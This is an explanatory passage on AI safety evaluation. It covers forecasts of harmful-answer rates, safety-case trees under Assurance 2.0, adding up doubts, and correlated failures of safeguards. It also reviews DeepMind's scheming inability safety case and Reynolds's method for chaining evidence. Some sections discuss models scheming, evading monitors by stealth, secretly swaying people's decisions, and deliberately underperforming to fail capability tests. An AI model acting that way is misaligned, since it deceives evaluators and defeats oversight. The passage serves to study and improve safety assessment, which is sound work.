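Forecasts can still help evaluators decide how to search for failures. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attacks on a fixed budget. They picked the better model in 63% of cases, and in 79% of the cases where the choice changed the result by more than a factor of 100.

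An evaluator can also check a forecast. In the example with 520 prompts, the forecast was that the riskiest of 52,000 prompts would have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. The evaluator could write 52,000 prompts, calculate their elicitation probabilities and send the riskiest one 300 times. If the forecast is right, there is a 99% chance of at least one harmful answer.

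## How do separate pieces of evidence combine into a safety claim?

A developer deciding whether to release the chatbot has several pieces of evidence, such as the 520 harmless answers, a check on the judge and records of how people used an earlier version. A safety case arranges this evidence as a tree. The claim the developer wants to establish is at the top, the propositions that would together make it true are below it, and each branch ends in evidence.

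Suppose the top claim is that the chatbot, once released, gives a harmful answer to fewer than 1% of harmful requests. This claim could rest on five premises. The doubts in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Premise | Evidence | Assessor's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The judge would flag at most 0.57% of answers to requests from the test pool | The 520 harmless answers | 5% |
| The judge catches at least 80% of harmful answers | Answers labelled by experts | 5% |
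| No kind of request is more than 1.25 times as common in use as in the test pool | Usage records | 10% |
| Recognising a test lowers the rate of harmful answers by at most a factor of 1.1 | Experiments on test awareness | 20% |
| The developer releases the version it tested | Release records | 1% |

If all five are true, the rate in use is at most

$$\frac{0.57\%}{0.8} \times 1.25 \times 1.1 \approx 0.98\%.$$

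### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed *Assurance 2.0*, a method for building and checking such trees. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method works and applies it to an AI system.

The developer begins with a positive case, in which every step from lower claims to a higher one must be logically valid. Making a step valid usually takes an extra premise, called a *side-claim*, that explains why the step works. The chatbot's tree needs a side-claim that the test matches real use in every other respect, such as which tools the chatbot can reach. Evidence can't prove a claim by logic alone, so assessors judge whether the evidence is strong enough. If it is, they treat the claim as true in the rest of the argument.

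Assessors weigh evidence by how much it raises the probability of a claim, since the claim may have been probable already. When a second piece of evidence $E_2$ joins a first piece $E_1$, the probability of claim $C$ changes by the factor

$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}.$$

New evidence raises confidence in a claim most when it was unlikely overall but likely if the claim is true. Suppose an assessor is 60% confident in a claim after one clean test, and a second test is certain to be clean if the claim is true. If the second test uses similar prompts, the assessor may have put the overall chance of a clean result at 98%, so getting one raises confidence only to 61%. If the second test is instead an attack by experts that the assessor gave a 70% overall chance of failing, its failure raises confidence to 86%.

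Critics then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt that a claim is true, that its evidence is good, or that good evidence supports the claim. Until someone resolves a defeater, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. Finally, assessors record any remaining doubts and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a numerical estimate of confidence only for a case that has passed these checks.

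### Adding up doubts

The chance that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of the separate doubts $d_1, \dots, d_n$. If the premises together imply the claim, then

$$P(\text{claim}) \ge 1 - (d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n).$$

This is the inequality behind the Bonferroni correction, and it holds whether or not the premises are independent. In the chatbot example, the doubts about the five premises add up to 41%, so the claim has a probability of at least 59%. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 64%. The assessor needs a prior to assign a 5% doubt to the test result, because 95% confidence isn't a 95% probability.

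Small doubts add up quickly in a long argument. If an argument has 20 premises and each has a 1% chance of being false, the conclusion has a probability of at least 80%. Assuming that the premises are independent raises this lower bound only to 82%.

The sum also shows where more evidence would help. If further trials removed all doubt about the judge's flag rate, the guaranteed minimum for the chatbot would rise only from 59% to 64%. But extra trials can also make the other premises easier to defend. With 5,200 harmless answers, the bound on the flag rate falls to 0.058%. The tree could then support the 1% claim with the premise that recognising a test lowers the rate by at most a factor of 11, instead of 1.1. An assessor would have less doubt about this much weaker premise.

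### When two safeguards fail together

A safety case may also claim that harm occurs only if two safeguards both fail. Suppose filters A and B each miss 1% of harmful answers. The share that gets past both can range from zero, if they never miss the same answer, to 1%, if they always miss the same ones. It is 0.01% only if their misses are independent. A correlation of just 0.1 raises it to about 0.11%, 11 times as high.

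Misses can coincide even if the filters' designers never spoke to each other, because some answers are harder to recognise. Suppose a tenth of harmful answers are in a secret code. Each filter misses 10% of these and catches everything else, so each misses 1% overall. Even if the filters' misses are unrelated among the coded answers, both miss

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.1\%$$

of all harmful answers, ten times the figure for independent filters.

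John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for this kind of coincidence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. In the experiment, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, without working together. The program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests to enter the experiment, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

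Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. That happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. The experiment tested student-written versions of a single program, so the tenfold excess doesn't carry over to AI safeguards. But the result is a good reason not to assume that separately built systems fail independently.

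AI safeguards may have more in common than those programs did, because different developers train their models on much of the same public text. For example, the panel of nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

A developer can avoid assuming independence by testing filter B on the answers that filter A missed:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses}).$$

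Suppose filter A is known to miss 1% of harmful answers, and filter B catches all 59 in a test set of harmful answers that A missed. The 95% upper bound on B's miss rate for such answers is 5%, so the two filters together miss at most 0.05% of harmful answers, with 95% confidence. But finding 59 answers that A misses takes about 5,900 harmful answers, and running both filters on 5,900 answers without a joint miss gives the same bound directly. The developer saves work only by using answers already known to get past A, and these may differ from the ones that get past it in use.

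### A probability for a cyber safety case

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an *inability argument*, an argument that a system can't cause a certain harm because it lacks the ability. They started from a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. Nobody can test a model for types of attack that don't exist yet, so the template relies partly on monitoring after release.

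Barrett and colleagues expanded one hypothetical part of the argument, the claim that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. It rests on three lower claims:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the AI offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.

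There is also a side-claim that these steps follow one another without delay. Each lower claim has its own evidence and side-claim, so the calculation needs seven probabilities.

Barrett and colleagues illustrate the method by assuming probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence. Multiplying these gives 43%, and including the values assumed for the four side-claims lowers the result to about 20%. The other method adds up the doubts, meaning each premise's probability of being false. These total more than 100%, so the premises don't guarantee the claim any probability above zero, although it may still be true. To reach 95% overall under either method, each of the seven premises would need a probability of about 99.3%.

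Doubts about the premises add up exactly only if no two premises can be false together, and the minimum holds without any such assumption. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that doubts add up exactly if they are independent, and that the minimum depends on independence.

Barrett and colleagues also tried producing probabilities for a safety case with a version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel had up to five rounds, but stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

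On 100 forecasting questions, Barrett and colleagues found the panel better calibrated than the forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. They then used it to estimate how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold. The estimates included 71% for cyber risks outpacing monitoring, 67% for developers having incentives not to shut a system down, and 19% for models scheming to get around fine-tuning. None of these estimates went into the 20% figure.

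Over ten repeated runs, each estimate had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 points, which shows that the procedure is repeatable. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency in the method's favour, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right, because 50 copies of one model share its mistakes whatever roles they play.

Barrett and colleagues object to the final probability for several reasons. The lower claims aren't independent, because the same staff and budget may support monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting the system down. Both methods also lower the result whenever someone adds a doubtful claim, so a more thorough case tends to score worse. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the figure to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues consider such adjustments subjective. They also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods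 negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves put little weight on the absolute number and recommend using it to compare arguments or find where to improve one.

Adding up doubts is unfair to a thorough case only when assessors give every small step a doubt of 1% out of habit, even if they have almost no reason to doubt it. Splitting a premise doubted at 10% into ten parts doubted at 1% each leaves the total doubt at 10%. If the split exposes an assumption nobody had counted, the total should rise, because the earlier figure was too low.

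### Grades instead of numbers

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, an April 2026 preprint, uses Assurance 2.0 with verbal grades. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved. Bloomfield helped to design the review, so the reviewers are applying a standard that one of them helped to create when they fault DeepMind for departing from the expected format.

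DeepMind argued that a model secretly pursuing its own aims would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is *stealth*, the ability to act without detection, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is *situational awareness*, knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. DeepMind then tested Gemini on tasks meant to stand in for these abilities and concluded that the model didn't have both.

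Showing that the model lacks either ability would be enough to support the safety claim, so the two sets of tests work like two safeguards. But the reviewers point out that they share a possible weakness, because a model with both abilities could fail both sets of tests by deliberately underperforming.

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number. The reviewers instead chose among five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

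| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grade |
|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak confirmation |
| It doesn't reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tasks measure | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak confirmation |

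The same test results received different grades because a model could have the broad ability and still fail the tests. In nine of the eleven awareness tasks, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish without changing a configuration file. A model that reliably did this would have passed, so failure is good evidence that Gemini doesn't. But a model might understand its situation and still fail because it gave up too early or used its tools badly. It might also build up awareness over several sessions, while most of the tests covered only one.

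As a hypothetical example, suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 90% of the time. If a model that reliably shows the measured behaviour fails 10% of the time, Gemini's failure favours the narrow claim by 9 to 1. The same failure favours the broad claim by only 1.5 to 1 if a model with broader awareness would still fail 60% of the time.

The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tasks gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim: covering up evidence of an action and evading a monitoring system. They counted two others as weak evidence against it. In one of these, current models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

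The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had tried to hide anything. If severe harm doesn't require stealth, better tests of stealth can't fix the argument. The example is less of a problem for the narrower claim in most of DeepMind's text, which concerns harm through scheming. The broader claim at the top of its diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that its aims conflicted with its developer's.

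The reviewers who did the grading found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the grades themselves weren't directly useful. The team couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, so it applied the stricter standard appropriate to a deployment decision.

### When supported steps don't form a chain

A company that builds on someone else's model may want to reuse the developer's safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working beside people. They treat DeepMind's safety case as a possible component of the robotics company's safety case. But DeepMind's argument concerns its internal use of Gemini, so even a sound version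 might not cover the robotics company's planned use.

Reynolds warns that support for each step doesn't automatically support the whole chain. To check that the steps connect, he explains, the end of one inference has to be compared with the start of the next. The two must match in five respects, which he calls fields.

His main example is a law firm in Ontario. A developer reports that its model scored highly on legal questions, and the firm is considering a product built on that model. The product searches a legal database and drafts research memos, which lawyers then review. Both the benchmark and the firm's work are "legal", but they differ in every field:

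| Field | Developer's benchmark | Firm's planned use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | The model with its database, instructions and lawyers' review |
| Population | Questions with the legal materials supplied | Research requests from the firm's own files |
| Conditions | The benchmark's prompt and scoring | The firm's database and review procedure |
| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect left in the final memo |
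| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Wherever a field differs, the firm needs further evidence to bridge the gap. Suppose the model answers 90% of the benchmark questions correctly, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of invented citations. Neither study measured omissions, so both figures can be right even if 20% of the final memos are seriously defective because they leave out an essential case.

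Reynolds gives a real example of a similar mistake. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved material from trusted databases. In a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, tools from two of the vendors, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Two inferences can match in all five fields and still fail to join. Reynolds therefore adds that their assumptions must be compatible, and that any uncertainty or shared data must carry through to the conclusion. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ the outcome for a draft memo and $Z$ the outcome after review. The probability of a final outcome is

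$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B).$$

A study of reviewers usually gives only $P(Z \mid D)$, the probability of the final outcome $Z$ given the draft outcome $D$, averaged over systems. Using that average is valid if the benchmark score gives no further information about the final outcome once the draft outcome is known.

Combining benchmark scores with an average review rate can rank systems wrongly if reviewers catch some kinds of defect more often than others. Suppose a system with a high benchmark score makes 10 defective drafts per 100 and a low-scoring system makes 40. Reviewers catch 45 of these 50, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts one defective final memo per 100 from the high-scoring system and four from the low-scoring one. But suppose the high-scoring system mostly omits cases, and reviewers catch only 6 of its 10 defective drafts, while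 the low-scoring system mostly invents citations, and they catch 39 of its 40. The high-scoring system then actually produces four defective final memos per 100, and the low-scoring system produces one.

The firm could also test its own memos directly. In Reynolds's worked example, which uses invented results, the firm tests 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee is due. The firm will accept a type of use if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious defects after review is below 3% and no final memo contains a citation that can't be traced to a source.

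On termination clauses, 1 of 200 final memos has a serious defect. The upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, so this use passes. When the firm adds irrelevant cases to the search results, 2 of 200 memos are defective and the upper bound is 3.11%, so that claim is unresolved. On notice periods, 18 of 200 memos are defective, and even the lower bound of 5.9% is above the limit.

Reynolds calls this *replacement* because the firm's test takes the place of the benchmark rather than confirming it. With only one system, the firm can't tell whether benchmark scores predict defects. To find out, it would have to run the same requests through several systems with different benchmark scores.

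Validity theory, as used in educational testing, arguably covers all this already. For the measurement theorist Michael Kane, validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. The evaluator has to set out the inferences that lead from the score to its use, support each one, and show that the whole argument is coherent and complete. A complete argument would include the assumptions that connect each inference to the next.

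Reynolds accepts that Kane's theory can accommodate the problem, but replies that Kane's warning about a chain being only as strong as its weakest link assumes that the inferences form a chain. In AI, developers, customers and outside evaluators often produce their studies separately, and someone assembles them later, so an evaluator first has to check whether the studies connect. Reynolds offers his comparison of fields as a systematic way to do that.

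Reynolds's contribution is therefore more a procedure than a new theory, and its value depends on whether it helps evaluators catch mistakes they would otherwise miss. He hasn't tested this, but suggests comparing the decisions of evaluators who use it with those of evaluators who don't.
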